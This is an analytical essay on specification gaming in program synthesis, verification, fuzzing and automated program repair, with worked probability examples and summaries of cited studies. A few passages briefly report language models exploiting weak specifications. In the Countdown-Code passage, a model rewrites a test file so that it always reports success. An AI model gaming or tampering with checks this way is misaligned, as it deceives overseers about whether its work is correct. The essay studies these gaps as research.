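# How the ratio of unintended to intended solutions shapes what stronger search finds

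## What a specification accepts and what its author meant

A formal specification states what a program must do, precisely enough for a computer to check. Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification on every permitted input, whereas ordinary testing only tries some inputs. Researchers have verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic library, and languages such as Dafny and Verus let programmers apply the method to everyday code. In these languages, the programmer writes a precondition stating which inputs are permitted and a postcondition stating what must be true of the output, and an automatic solver tries to find the proof. Proof assistants such as Lean are used similarly in mathematics, with a formal theorem statement in place of the specification and a proof in place of the program.

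Software can also search for the program or proof itself, proposing candidates until one passes. The *search space* is the set of all candidates that the search could propose. In syntax-guided synthesis, a branch of automatic programming, the user supplies a grammar along with the specification, and *Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) defines the search space as the set of expressions that the grammar allows. The *verifier* is the program that checks whether a candidate meets the specification. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function that takes a specification and a candidate and returns 1 for acceptance or 0 for rejection. A verifier is *sound* if it accepts only candidates that meet the specification, though it may still reject some that do. Verus, for example, is sound but can fail to find the proof for a correct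 program, so a candidate there consists of the code plus any proof steps the verifier needs.

The *satisfying set* consists of the candidates in the search space that the verifier accepts. An *intended solution* is a member of this set that does what the specification's author wanted. An *exploit*, or unintended solution, is a member that does not, whether the search was designed to find loopholes or found one by chance.

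### The larger of two numbers

Suppose an author wants a program that returns the larger of two natural numbers, x and y, but specifies only that the result must be at least x and at least y. The correct program meets both conditions. A program that returns x + y also meets them, because adding a natural number never makes a total smaller, and a sound verifier accepts it. On the input (3, 5), the author wanted 5, but the conditions permit 5 and every number above it, including the 8 that the sum program returns.

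The same gap appears in *Accurate Programming* (2011), a tutorial by Taha, Gaspes and Page that uses the same task. They point out that the conditions ask for *an* upper bound of the two numbers, while the maximum is the *least* upper bound. The specification can be repaired by adding "least", or by adding the clause "the result equals x or the result equals y". With that clause, only the maximum satisfies the specification. If the result is x, the original condition that it is at least y means that x is the maximum, and the same reasoning applies if the result is y. Raghothaman and Udupa (2014), in *Language to Specify Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems*, include this clause in their own specification of the maximum, which covers all integers. Over the integers, x + y would fail even the two original conditions, since 3 and −1 add up to 2, which is less than 3, so the functions a formula accepts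 depend on its range of inputs as well as its wording.

Many programs can compute the same function. For example, "if x ≤ y return y, otherwise return x" computes the maximum of x and y, and so does the same program with a pointless "+ 0" at the end. A search proposes programs, so the satisfying set contains programs, not functions. Comparing the number of exploits with the number of intended solutions therefore makes sense only if the search space is finite, for example because program length is limited.

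### Why acceptance does not reveal intention

The verifier's only inputs are a specification and a candidate, so it cannot check whether the candidate does what the author meant. For the faulty specification, it returns 1 for both x + y and the correct program. Better proof methods would not change either verdict, because both candidates satisfy the specification.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give a standard example in *claimcheck*. A programmer who wants to sort a list specifies only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Their benchmark contains 182 Dafny examples in which the formal contract and its English description disagree, and Dafny verifies all of them. The benchmark they drew on includes only examples that verify, so this result shows that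 such mismatches can pass verification but not how common they are.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on frequency in *DafnyCert*. They call a specification *strong* if it permits exactly one output for every input, and *weak* if it permits more than one output for some input. The two-condition maximum is weak, and the repaired version is strong. Their tool proves that a specification is weak by producing a second program that also verifies and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. One specification in their collection is for a program that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder. Its postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 verifies. For a ladder whose single rung is 463 units up, with a reach of 1 unit, the original program returns 462.

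In one of Silva and colleagues' two data sets, human annotators had judged whether specifications from GPT-4 and PaLM-2 captured the intended behaviour. The paper's counts imply that the annotators labelled 185 of these as strong, and 19 of the 185 turned out to be weak. So about one in ten of the specifications they approved had the fault they were checking for, even though the problems were small and self-contained. The rate is far higher in the other data set, but a language model produced those labels, which often recorded only the prompt that a specification came from. Larger systems have the problem too. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require it to execute each request exactly once. The original code did so anyway, but when other researchers switched off the code that filters out repeated requests, the system still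 verified.

Weakness in this sense is not always a fault. If the task is to return any pair of numbers with no common factor, a good specification accepts many outputs. Weakness implies an exploit only when the task has a single right answer, a condition that Silva and colleagues state.

### Where exploits come from

The two-condition maximum is a specification too weak for its purpose, because it accepts unintended solutions as well as the intended one. In the extreme case, which *VerusEval* (2026) describes, the postcondition is always true or no input satisfies the precondition, so every program verifies. More often the author captures part of the idea. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well language models write specifications, one model had to express that two numbers share no common factor. It wrote instead that they are not both even, which admits the pair (3, 6). *A benchmark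 for vericoding* (2025) records a language model exploiting such a gap in a specification for sorting a list and removing its duplicates. The specification required that a number appear in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. An empty result satisfies this condition, because both halves are false for every number.

Other specifications misstate the purpose. Amster and colleagues include a contract for a program that should remove the first element of an array, but a wrong index makes the contract require removing the last. This precise contract accepts only the wrong behaviour, so the correct program fails. Silva and colleagues found a specification of this type among the human-labelled ones. It was strong by their definition but did not match the English description. In the running example, writing "at most" for "at least" in the repaired version would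 have the same effect, because only the smaller of the two numbers would satisfy it. The satisfying set then has no intended solutions, so no search can return one, however long it runs. Adding clauses cannot help, because they can only remove candidates. A formal theorem statement that misstates the original mathematical problem also belongs in this category.

A single specification can reject some correct programs and accept some wrong ones, and each error changes the ratio of exploits to intended solutions.

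The remaining source is a faulty verifier, which accepts candidates that do not meet the specification. Dafny, for example, has an "assume" statement that instructs the verifier to take a claim as given. A program that returns 0 and then assumes that 0 is the larger number would pass the repaired specification if nobody screened for the trick, though Silva and colleagues' checking tool does. Removing such exploits requires repairing the checker, not the specification. The argument about the ratio of exploits to intended solutions assumes a sound verifier, so it covers only weak or misstated specifications. Faults in the specification and faults in the verifier are not always easy to separate. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of real software issues with machine-checked proofs, notes that a specification over unbounded integers can fail to match code that runs on fixed-size machine integers,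 and one could blame that on the specification or on the tools that translate the code for the solver.

### When the author has not decided

A specification's author often has no definite intention, so the satisfying set can't always be sorted into intended solutions and exploits. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that repeats, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A user who had never considered the difference might accept either. Taha and colleagues describe a customer who asks for the sum of the numbers from 0 to n but doesn't say what should happen when n is negative. Taha and colleagues choose to return 0. A program that stopped with an error message would be neither an intended solution nor an exploit until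 the customer decided what they wanted.

Only the author can settle such cases. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) treats this as a property of the problem, not a limitation of current tools, and Lahiri likewise holds that only the user can certify a specification as correct. He describes TiCoder, an interactive tool that finds inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user to classify each proposed output as "Yes", "No" or "Undef", the last for cases the user's intention does not cover.

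Undecided candidates make the ratio of unintended to intended solutions a range. Suppose a satisfying set has four intended solutions, four exploits and two undecided programs. The ratio is 1 if the undecided programs are left out, 1.5 if they count as exploits, and about 0.67 if they count as intended. When the undecided group is large, a single figure for the ratio is not very informative.

Treating every departure from a reference program as an exploit is also a mistake. *SWE-Proof* argues that a specification ought to admit every correct implementation, so a verified candidate that differs from the reference may simply be another correct program. Someone has to compare it with the task to find out. This seems manageable for small textbook tasks. Two members of Silva's team independently compared ten specifications with their English descriptions and agreed on all ten. But that is a small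 sample, and a request for a whole application would leave far more undecided than a textbook task does.

### Tests and formal specifications

Few programs have a formal specification. Lyu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Programming*, observe that software engineers are reluctant to write them and that large systems generally lack one. Programs have test suites instead, which list inputs with the outputs they should produce. A test suite is a specification in the broad sense, since a machine can check a program against it, but it constrains the program's output on only finitely many inputs. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, explain in logical terms that one passed test settles a claim about one input, but no finite list of passed tests establishes a claim about all inputs.

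The difference affects which wrong programs a specification accepts. Taha and colleagues test for the maximum with examples such as (1, 5) giving 5, (1, 1) giving 1 and (3, 2) giving 3. Their tutorial also includes a program that passes these three tests and computes the maximum correctly except on the input (42, 42), where it returns 43.

| Program | Three tests | Two conditions | Repaired specification |
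|---|---|---|---|
| Correct maximum | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| x + y | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| Right on the three tested inputs, 0 elsewhere | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Maximum, but 43 on (42, 42) | accepted | accepted | rejected |

The sum program satisfies the formal specification but fails every test, while the program that memorises three answers passes every test but violates the specification. Tests fix the exact output for a few inputs and leave the rest unconstrained, whereas a weak formal specification constrains every input loosely. Padhi and colleagues call a candidate "spurious" if it fits the examples seen so far but violates the specification. In the kind of synthesis they study, the verifier catches these candidates and returns a counterexample. It would return none for x + y, which satisfies both conditions.

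Much of the evidence on exploits comes from programs with test suites, especially from automated program repair, in which a tool searches for a change to a faulty program that makes its tests pass. Lyu and colleagues describe the central difficulty there as overfitting, where the repaired program passes the tests the tool was given but fails others. These results bear on formal specifications by analogy, since in both settings a search draws from a set of accepted candidates that includes some nobody wanted. The measured ratios do not carry over, because a ratio measured against a test suite depends on which inputs are untested, and a formal specification of the same task has different gaps, or none. Candidates for a formal specification also need a proof, which may be easier or harder to find for an exploit than for the intended program.

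### The argument in brief

A verifier accepts x + y just as it accepts the correct program, so it cannot steer a search towards either. What the search returns depends on its *search weights*, the probabilities with which it proposes each candidate, summed separately over the exploits and the intended solutions. If every candidate has the same weight, the ratio of exploits to intended solutions determines how often the search returns an exploit. If not, a few heavily weighted exploits can outweigh many intended solutions. Suppose that a search, whether a simple enumerator or a model trained on verified code, proposes sum programs nine times as often as correct ones. Then about nine in ten of its accepted proposals will be exploits, however many attempts it makes. A longer run will return more of both and is more likely to find at least one of each. Strength alone therefore does not determine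 how often exploits appear. Kang and Kim prove a related result about search with a verifier, that a better proposer changes the order in which candidates arrive but not which questions the verifier can settle. Order still matters to anyone who stops at the first accepted candidate, and a stronger search may well have different weights from a weaker one. The argument can fail if those weights move towards the intended solutions as strength grows.

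## Finding more exploits versus finding a larger share of them

A longer search finds more exploits and more intended solutions, so the number of exploits can grow while their share of the accepted solutions stays the same.

### Drawing candidates at random

Suppose a search draws candidates independently at random from a fixed space, so the same candidate can come up more than once. Each draw produces an exploit with probability u, an intended solution with probability i, and otherwise a candidate that the verifier rejects.

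After n draws, the search has found n·u exploits on average. The chance that it has found at least one is 1 − (1 − u)^n, because (1 − u)^n is the chance that no draw finds one. If u is above zero, both figures rise with n, and the second approaches 1. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per draw has about a 63% chance of appearing in a million draws.

The search also finds n·i intended solutions on average, so exploits make up n·u / (n·u + n·i) of the solutions the verifier accepts. The n cancels, leaving u/(u + i). The share in a single run varies around that value, and varies less as the run collects more solutions, but extra draws do not change the value itself.

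The first accepted solution follows the same fraction. Write r = 1 − u − i for the chance of a rejection. The search gets k rejections and then an exploit with probability r^k·u. Adding this up over a budget of n draws gives u(1 − r^n)/(u + i), and the chance that the budget produces any accepted solution at all is 1 − r^n. Dividing the first by the second leaves u/(u + i) again. So among runs that return something, the fraction that return an exploit first is the same for ten draws as for ten million. (The chance of ending up with an exploit does rise with the budget, but only because fewer runs come back empty, and the chance of ending up with an intended solution rises by the same factor.)

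### The 24 accepted functions

The faulty specification of the maximum requires only that the result be at least x and at least y. Let x and y each be 0 or 1, and let the result be 0, 1 or 2. There are four inputs with three possible results each, so there are 3^4 = 81 possible functions. On the input (0, 0), the specification permits all three results. On each of the other three inputs, it permits only 1 and 2. It therefore accepts 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 functions, of which one is the maximum and the other 23, including the sum, are exploits.

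If the search draws all 81 functions with equal probability, each draw is an exploit with probability u = 23/81 and the intended function with probability i = 1/81, so the first accepted function is an exploit with probability 23/24, about 96%. The average number of different exploits found grows with the number of draws. Each function turns up within n draws with probability 1 − (80/81)^n, so the search finds 23 × (1 − (80/81)^n) different exploits on average.

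| Draws | Exploits drawn, on average | Chance of at least one | Different exploits seen, on average | Chance that the first accepted function is an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 28% | 0.28 | 23/24 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 96% | 2.7 | 23/24 |
| 100 | 28 | over 99.9% | 16.4 | 23/24 |
| 500 | 142 | over 99.9% | 22.95 | 23/24 |

The second column grows without limit because the search keeps drawing the same functions again, while the fourth levels off at 23. A search without repeats would find all 23 exploits within 81 draws. Its first accepted function would still be an exploit 23 times in 24, because each of the 24 accepted functions is equally likely to come first.

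### Cases where count and share part ways

Changing the budget moves only the count. Changing u and i as well can produce any combination, as these made-up searches show.

| Search | Draws | u | i | Exploits, on average | Share of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2 | 50% |
| Ten times the draws | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 20 | 50% |
| Exploits three times as likely | 100 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 6 | 75% |
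| Intended solutions a quarter as likely | 100 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 2 | 80% |
| Ten times the draws, and better aim | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 10 | 10% |

The last row is probably the most worth remembering when someone reports that a stronger system found more exploits. That search returns five times as many exploits as the starting point, but a user who takes one of its accepted solutions is one-fifth as likely to get an exploit.

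When candidates have unequal weights, removing duplicates can raise the share of exploits as the budget grows, even though the search proposes them at the same rate. Suppose a search proposes the correct maximum half the time and each of the 23 exploits one time in a hundred. Exploits make up 0.23/0.73, or about 32%, of its accepted draws at any budget. The collection of distinct functions starts at that mix but ends at 23 exploits to one intended solution, because further draws of the maximum add nothing new.

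*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a security vendor's test in which language models scanned the same code for vulnerabilities five times, shows a similar drift. Of the 158 distinct findings that matched those of the vendor's analysis tool, 134 came up in all five scans. Of the 161 that did not, 80 came up only once and 22 came up every time. These counts imply that unmatched findings made up about a third of an average scan but half of the distinct findings across all five scans combined. Some unmatched findings may be real vulnerabilities that the vendor's tool missed, so the figures show how repetition changes the mix but don't measure how often the models were wrong.

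### Who needs which

Anyone who uses the first accepted result needs to know what share of accepted solutions are exploits. A programmer who asks a tool for a verified maximum function and ships the program it returns has in effect made one draw from the accepted solutions. In the example above, that programmer gets the wrong function 23 times in 24, whether the tool made a hundred attempts or a billion. Reading the accepted programs one by one until the right one appears takes 24 readings on average, and a longer search produces more programs to read but doesn't lower that average.

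An attacker who needs only one exploit cares about the chance of finding at least one in n attempts, 1 − (1 − u)^n. This does not depend on i, so a system that returns intended solutions 99.9% of the time can still give the attacker an exploit. A defender who wants to fix every exploit needs to know how many different ones have been found and, if possible, how many have not.

The same organisation can need both a high count of real bugs and a low share of false reports. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how the browser's developers used AI models to find and fix security bugs, a hunt in which the count mattered most. According to the post, AI-written bug reports to open-source projects had been mostly known, a few months earlier, for being plausible but wrong. Such reports take little effort to produce but a long time to check, so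 a maintainer with a full inbox wants to know what share of them are false.

### How the count grows with effort

Most of the data on counts come from *fuzzing*, a way of testing software in which a program feeds the software huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. An input that triggers a bug corresponds to an exploit here, but nothing corresponds to an intended solution. Fuzzing can therefore show how the number of exploits grows with the budget, but not their share of solutions.

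Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, collected more than four CPU years of data from nearly 300 open-source programs. They ran LibFuzzer, a widely used fuzzer, for six hours at a time, four times on each of 263 programs from Google's OSS-Fuzz testing service and twenty times on each of 25 benchmark programs with known vulnerabilities. They ran another, AFL, for days on six larger programs. To estimate what more machines would have achieved, they divided the time stamps in their recordings rather than running more machines, so a six-hour run stands in for 45 minutes on eight machines. This assumes that machines cooperate without overhead.

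Adding machines greatly reduced the time needed to find the same bugs. On the rescaled data, 512 machines needed under a minute to crash as many OSS-Fuzz programs as one machine crashed in five hours and 55 minutes. But when the time was held fixed, each doubling of the machines added only roughly the same number of new bugs. A straight-line fit of additional bugs against the logarithm of the number of machines accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. Böhme and Falk call it an empirical law that finding linearly more bugs in the same time requires exponentially more machines.

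Böhme and Falk explain the law with the random-draw model, giving each bug its own probability p. The expected number of different bugs found after n inputs is the sum of 1 − (1 − p)^n over all bugs. A bug with probability p tends to turn up after about 1/p inputs. If the second-likeliest bug is half as likely as the first, the third half as likely as the second, and so on, then doubling the number of inputs finds about one more bug. The law depends on that spread of probabilities, and they say that it fails when all bugs are equally likely. The 23 exploits in the example are equally likely, so the number found rises almost in proportion to the number of draws at first and then levels off abruptly.

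It is less clear how far to trust the law beyond Böhme and Falk's data. Much of the evidence is about how much of a program's code the fuzzer reached, which is only a stand-in for bugs. The vulnerability counts come from 25 programs, which contain a limited number of vulnerabilities, so that curve must eventually flatten. The formula also describes a fuzzer whose probabilities never change, whereas LibFuzzer and AFL keep inputs that reach new code and build on them. The curves had much the same shape anyway, and Böhme and Falk asked others to test the law with other tools.

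Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *UniFuzz*, ran a fuzzer on up to 128 real processor cores and reported that many cores for a short time outperformed one core for a proportionally long time. They suggest that this might threaten the law. They explain that AFL spends extra effort on an input the first time it opens a new path through the program, and that parallel copies that find the same path at the same moment all receive this bonus. In one test with 32 units of computation, the parallel version awarded 1,501 such bonuses, against 544 for a single core. But given equal total computation, the parallel version generated on average 1.16 times as many inputs at 4 units and 1.13 times as many at 128. A constant advantage shifts a logarithmic curve without changing its shape, so the law probably still holds.

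Returns also fall over longer histories. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, examined about 1.12 million short fuzzing sessions on 878 OSS-Fuzz projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. The figure first fell below 5% at session 26 and then hovered around a median of 2.19%. But developers kept changing the code, and an earlier study that Shirai and colleagues cite found that recent changes had introduced 77% of fuzzing bugs. Later sessions were searching a different space from the first, and the bugs they found may mostly have been introduced since then. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites another study, by Zhao and Liu, in which discovery rates fell over time in all six projects examined.

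The rate of discovery can fall whether or not the total has a ceiling. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate of vulnerability discovery as starting near a constant C and declining as a power α of time. If α is 1, the total grows with the logarithm of time, as in Böhme and Falk's law. If α is below 1, the total grows faster than that, and if α is above 1, it approaches a limit. Several of these curves can fit early data about equally well. In *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that coding agents find with those that maintainers fix, the researchers tried to estimate how many bugs a set of code repositories contained at a chosen starting date. Maintainers had since fixed 2,445 of them, which is a lower bound, but the record of fixes gave no finite upper bound.

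Language-model searches repeat themselves in much the same way. For *The History Is the Detector* (2026), researchers ran the same AI agent ten times on one snapshot of Pillow, an image-processing library. Each run reported between 125 and 147 suspected flaws. Together, the runs reported 243 different ones, 56 of which appeared every time. Three runs found about 76% of the 243 on average and five runs about 86%, so the curve flattens here too. Such a curve can mislead a defender. Pillow's developers later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in that snapshot, but an earlier filtering step had passed only five of them to the agent, so no number of further runs would have found the other 16.

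When a larger budget stops finding more bugs, a different search may still help. Team Atlanta, which competed in a US government contest in automated security, reports in *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* that the hard Java vulnerabilities needed structured inputs that random mutation could not produce, so the team combined its fuzzer with language-model agents. Simon Willison reports that Firefox had between 17 and 31 security fixes a month throughout 2025 and 423 in April 2026, around the time of the bug hunt with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. These counts include fixes from all sources, and effort probably rose along with capability, but a jump that large looks more like the result of a search with different probabilities of finding each bug than of the old search with a larger budget.

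### Infinite sets and the unit of counting

So far, "the ratio of exploits to intended solutions" has meant one count divided by another. The example made it easy to compute by using a finite space and counting functions, but both choices affect the ratio. If x, y and the result can be any natural number, infinitely many functions meet the faulty specification and only one of them is the maximum. If we count program texts instead of functions, padding such as "+ 0" makes the number of intended solutions infinite too, and the ratio becomes infinity divided by infinity.

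Limiting program length makes the ratio finite again, but it still depends on what is counted. For example, a tiny language might accept only "x + y", "y + x" and four ways of writing the maximum with a single comparison (two choices of which number to test first, each with "<" or "≤"). There is one exploit for one intended solution if we count functions, a ratio of 1, but two exploits for four intended solutions if we count program texts, a ratio of 0.5. A slightly different grammar would give a third ratio. People who count bugs constantly face the same problem. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* cites a fuzzing effort in which 4,000 crashes were reduced to 363 distinct bugs. Zhou and colleagues counted an average of 689 "unique" crashes in one C++ library, in which they list seven previously unreported vulnerabilities.

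Adding up the candidates' search weights, instead of counting the candidates, avoids this problem and gives the u and i of the random-draw model. These totals stay finite in an infinite space because probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. Suppose a search has probability 0.09/2^(k+1) of writing the sum program with k pointless additions of zero, and probability 0.01/2^(k+1) of writing the maximum program with k of them. Each program has infinitely many variants, but the totals are u = 0.09 and i = 0.01, a ratio of 9. Grouping program texts by the function they compute doesn't change the totals, since a function's weight is the sum of the weights of its texts.

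The plain ratio depends only on the specification and the space of candidates, but the weighted ratio also depends on the search, so two tools working on the same faulty specification can have very different ratios. The plain ratio assumes that a search weights every candidate equally, which few real searches do. In the example, 23 of the 24 accepted functions are exploits, but a language model asked in English for the larger of two numbers would almost certainly write the maximum function.

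### Whether the claim is a tautology

Using weights makes a second objection more pressing. If u is defined as how often the search proposes exploits, then the claim that a search returns exploits in proportion to u seems true by definition. For one fixed search it is, because the formula u/(u + i) follows from the rules of probability and no experiment could contradict it.

An experiment could contradict the assumption that u/i stays constant while something else, such as the search budget, changes. The weighted version predicts that a search which returned 90 exploits among its first 100 accepted solutions will return about 90% exploits among its next 10,000. The sampling error on the first figure is about 3 percentage points, so a later share of 60% would show that the weights had changed during the run. That could easily happen with a tool that adjusts its proposals to earlier results.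 The weighted version also predicts that many short runs, each stopping at its first accepted solution, should return the same share of exploits as one long run. A large gap between the two would mean that the search reaches one kind of solution sooner than its long-run weights suggest.

The effect of model strength is harder to determine because some improvements only reduce the number of failed proposals, while others change what the model tends to propose. In the first case, a better model might raise u from 0.009 to 0.09 and i from 0.001 to 0.01, finding ten times as many exploits per attempt while their share stays at 90%. Telling the two kinds of improvement apart requires estimating u/i for a series of increasingly strong models on the same specification. A steady rise or fall in u/i would refute the claim that strength matters little, even though u/(u + i) would still be correct for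 each model. A rise would be the unwelcome result, since stronger models would find a larger share of exploits.

Such a test requires knowing which accepted solutions are exploits, and finding that out usually takes the most work. *Countdown-Code* (2026) offers a setting where it takes little. A model writes code for an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. One check decides whether the model's tests pass, and a second, which the model never sees in training, compares the answer exactly with the original puzzle. Runs that pass only the first check give an estimate of u, and runs that pass both give an estimate of i. The setting is an imperfect match because the model can also cheat by rewriting the test file so that it always reports success, which is tampering with the verifier rather than exploiting a weak specification. Locking that file would remove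 the problem. Small shares would still be hard to measure, since 300 accepted solutions with no exploits are compatible with a share of about 1%.

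## Larger search spaces and the ratio of wrong to right solutions

Searching the same space for longer doesn't change which candidates satisfy the specification, but enlarging the space can. A programmer might, for example, add an operator to a synthesis tool's grammar or let a repair tool edit more of a program. The new candidates include exploits and sometimes intended solutions, so the ratio of exploits to intended solutions can rise or fall.

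### Counting expressions by size

Suppose x and y are natural numbers, and a search for their maximum builds expressions from x, y, 0, 1, addition and the conditional "if a is at least b then c else d". The size of an expression is the number of leaves and operators in it, so x + y has size 3. A conditional contains two operators, "if" and "at least". The shortest expressions for the maximum are therefore "if x is at least y then x else y" and "if y is at least x then y else x", which both have size 6.

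Expressions without a conditional are sums, and a sum meets the faulty specification exactly when it contains both x and y. At size 3 there are two such sums, x + y and y + x. A sum of size 5 has three leaves, which can be filled in 64 ways. Of these, 18 include both variables, and each can be bracketed in two ways, giving 36 more exploits. All 256 expressions of size 6 are conditionals, and the verifier accepts only the two that compute the maximum. Expressions of size 7 are all sums with four leaves. Of the 256 ways to fill the leaves, 110 include both variables, and each can be bracketed in five ways, giving 550 exploits.

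| Largest size allowed | Expressions in the space | Exploits | Intended expressions | Exploits per intended expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 38 | 0 | none to compare |
| 6 | 404 | 38 | 2 | 19 |
| 7 | 1,684 | 588 | 2 | 294 |
| 8 | 7,828 | 896 | 26 | about 34 |
| 9 | 22,164 | 8,876 | 26 | about 341 |

Going from size 6 to size 7 adds hundreds of exploits and no intended expressions. Size 8 adds only 308 exploits and 24 intended expressions, such as the maximum with a redundant "+ 0" in one branch, or with the test "x is at least y + 1" in place of "x is at least y", so the ratio drops. Size 9 again adds only sums, and the ratio goes back up. So whether a larger space is worse depends on which candidates it adds, and in this grammar that alternates from one size to the next.

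When a search draws expressions with equal probability, going from size 6 to size 7 raises the share of exploits among its accepted solutions from 95% to 99.7%. It also lowers the chance that a single draw is the maximum from 1 in 202 to 1 in 842, because there are four times as many expressions to draw from. Even someone who could recognise the maximum on sight would need four times as many draws, on average, to find it.

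These ratios compare numbers of expressions, many of which compute the same function. The 588 exploits up to size 7 compute only ten functions, including x + y, x + y + 1 and 2x + y, so the ratio of unintended to intended functions is 10, compared with 4 for the space up to size 6. A search that tries shorter expressions first returns x + y in each of these spaces, whatever the ratio is.

### Right and wrong patches in program repair

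Long and Rinard (2016) did the same kind of counting on real software in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*. They widened the set of changes that two of their own program repair tools, SPR and Prophet, could make, and recorded how many right and wrong patches the tools found.

Both tools start from a faulty program and a test suite that includes at least one test the program fails. They first rank the program's statements by suspicion, placing a statement high if the failing tests execute it often and the passing tests rarely do. They then apply a fixed list of changes to the top statements: tightening or loosening a condition, putting a condition in front of a statement, inserting an early exit, swapping one variable for another, or copying a statement from elsewhere. A patch that passes every test is called plausible, but it may not be correct.

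In *Staged Program Repair with Condition Synthesis*, Long and Rinard describe a bug in the PHP interpreter. The interpreter crashed when a program created a date object from a null string, because the code checked the string's length instead of whether the string existed. Their repair system, SPR, had one failing test and 6,974 passing tests to work with. It loosened the faulty condition to also accept any string that existed, and the result was functionally equivalent to the PHP developers' fix.

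Such a success was not typical. SPR found a plausible patch for 37 or 38 of the 69 defects in the benchmark (the paper gives both figures), and its first plausible patch was correct for 11 of them.

The developers of GenProg, an earlier repair tool, collected the 69 defects from eight large open-source programs. In the 2016 study, Long and Rinard varied the search space in three ways. The tools could modify the top 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 statements. One optional extension allowed conditions to use "less than" and "greater than" as well as equality, and to compare two quantities in the program as well as a quantity and a constant. The other allowed the tools to replace a value with a small arithmetic expression. The combinations make 16 search spaces, and the standard configuration is 200 statements with no extension. Long and Rinard generated every space for every defect and checked whether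 it held a correct patch. For the 24 defects where at least one space did, they ran both tools on all 16 spaces for up to 12 hours each. The experiments took over 9,000 hours of processor time.

Correct patches were scarce. No search space contained a correct patch for 45 of the 69 defects. For 15 of the other 24, no space contained more than one, and the largest number for any defect was four. In most programs, plausible patches were hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones. PHP was the exception, with tens of plausible patches per defect. The table totals what Prophet found within the time limit across all the defects in each group.

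| Programs | Search space | Plausible patches | Correct ones among them | Wrong patches per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP, 13 defects | standard | 285 | 18 | 15 |
| PHP, 13 defects | richer conditions | 447 | 13 | 33 |
| The others, 11 defects | standard | 2,564 | 7 | 365 |
| The others, 11 defects | richer conditions | 10,968 | 6 | 1,827 |

Long and Rinard attribute the difference between PHP and the other programs to PHP's test suite, which has 8,471 tests. The next largest suite in the benchmark has 773 and the smallest has 12. For three PHP defects, the tests were strong enough that every plausible patch was correct. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on a comparison of one program with seven others, and PHP differs from them in more than its tests.

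The figures also depend on how researchers judge correctness. Long and Rinard say that all the correct patches in their spaces were small and matched the developers' own, and that telling correct patches from incorrect ones was never difficult. But checking for a match with the developer's patch could miss correct patches written differently. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how researchers judge patches, cites a study of 177 patches judged correct. Of these, 45 differed in their text from the developer's patch, and some changed a different part of the program. Even if Long and Rinard had overlooked as many correct patches as they found, the ratio for the seven other programs would still be about 180 in the standard space.

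### Blocked patches and lost time

A developer who uses such a tool usually looks at the first plausible patch. Long and Rinard say that a wrong patch *blocks* the correct one if it comes up first. The tool then never offers the correct patch, even though its search space contains it.

Widening the search space helped at first. With 100 statements, the space contained a correct patch for 16 defects, and Prophet's first plausible patch was correct for 12 of them. With 200 statements, those numbers rose to 19 and 15. In larger spaces, the number of defects with a correct patch kept rising, to 24 in the largest, but the number Prophet solved with its first plausible patch fell to 6. Wrong patches blocked the correct one for 4 defects in the standard space and 11 in the largest. In the largest space, Prophet also found no plausible patch within 12 hours for another 7 defects that had a correct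 one, which happened to no defect in the standard space.

Long and Rinard name two separate causes. Additional plausible patches are found before the correct one, and additional candidates of every kind, most of which fail the tests, use up time. The PHP results make it possible to separate the two causes, because every space with at least 200 statements contained a correct patch for the same 13 defects.

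| Prophet on 13 PHP defects | Correct patch first | Wrong patch first | No plausible patch in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 statements | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 200 statements, richer conditions | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 2,000 statements | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 2,000 statements, both extensions | 4 | 4 | 5 |

With richer conditions, Prophet found the correct patch first for three fewer defects. The whole drop came from wrong patches being found before correct ones, since no run hit the time limit. Considering 2,000 statements caused the same drop, but because the search ran out of time. The average search space grew about twelvefold, four runs ended without a patch, and one fewer defect had a wrong patch first. With both changes, the correct patch came first for only 4 defects instead of 10.

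The share of Prophet's first plausible patches that were wrong separates the causes even more clearly. In the standard space, 3 of 13 were wrong (23%), compared with 2 of 9 (22%) with 2,000 statements and 6 of 13 (46%) with richer conditions. Adding statements slowed Prophet but barely changed the share of wrong patches, while adding conditions doubled that share without changing the speed. These counts are small, and a difference of two or three defects could be partly luck, but they match the arithmetic of the expressions, where the effect of a larger space on the ratio depended on which candidates were added.

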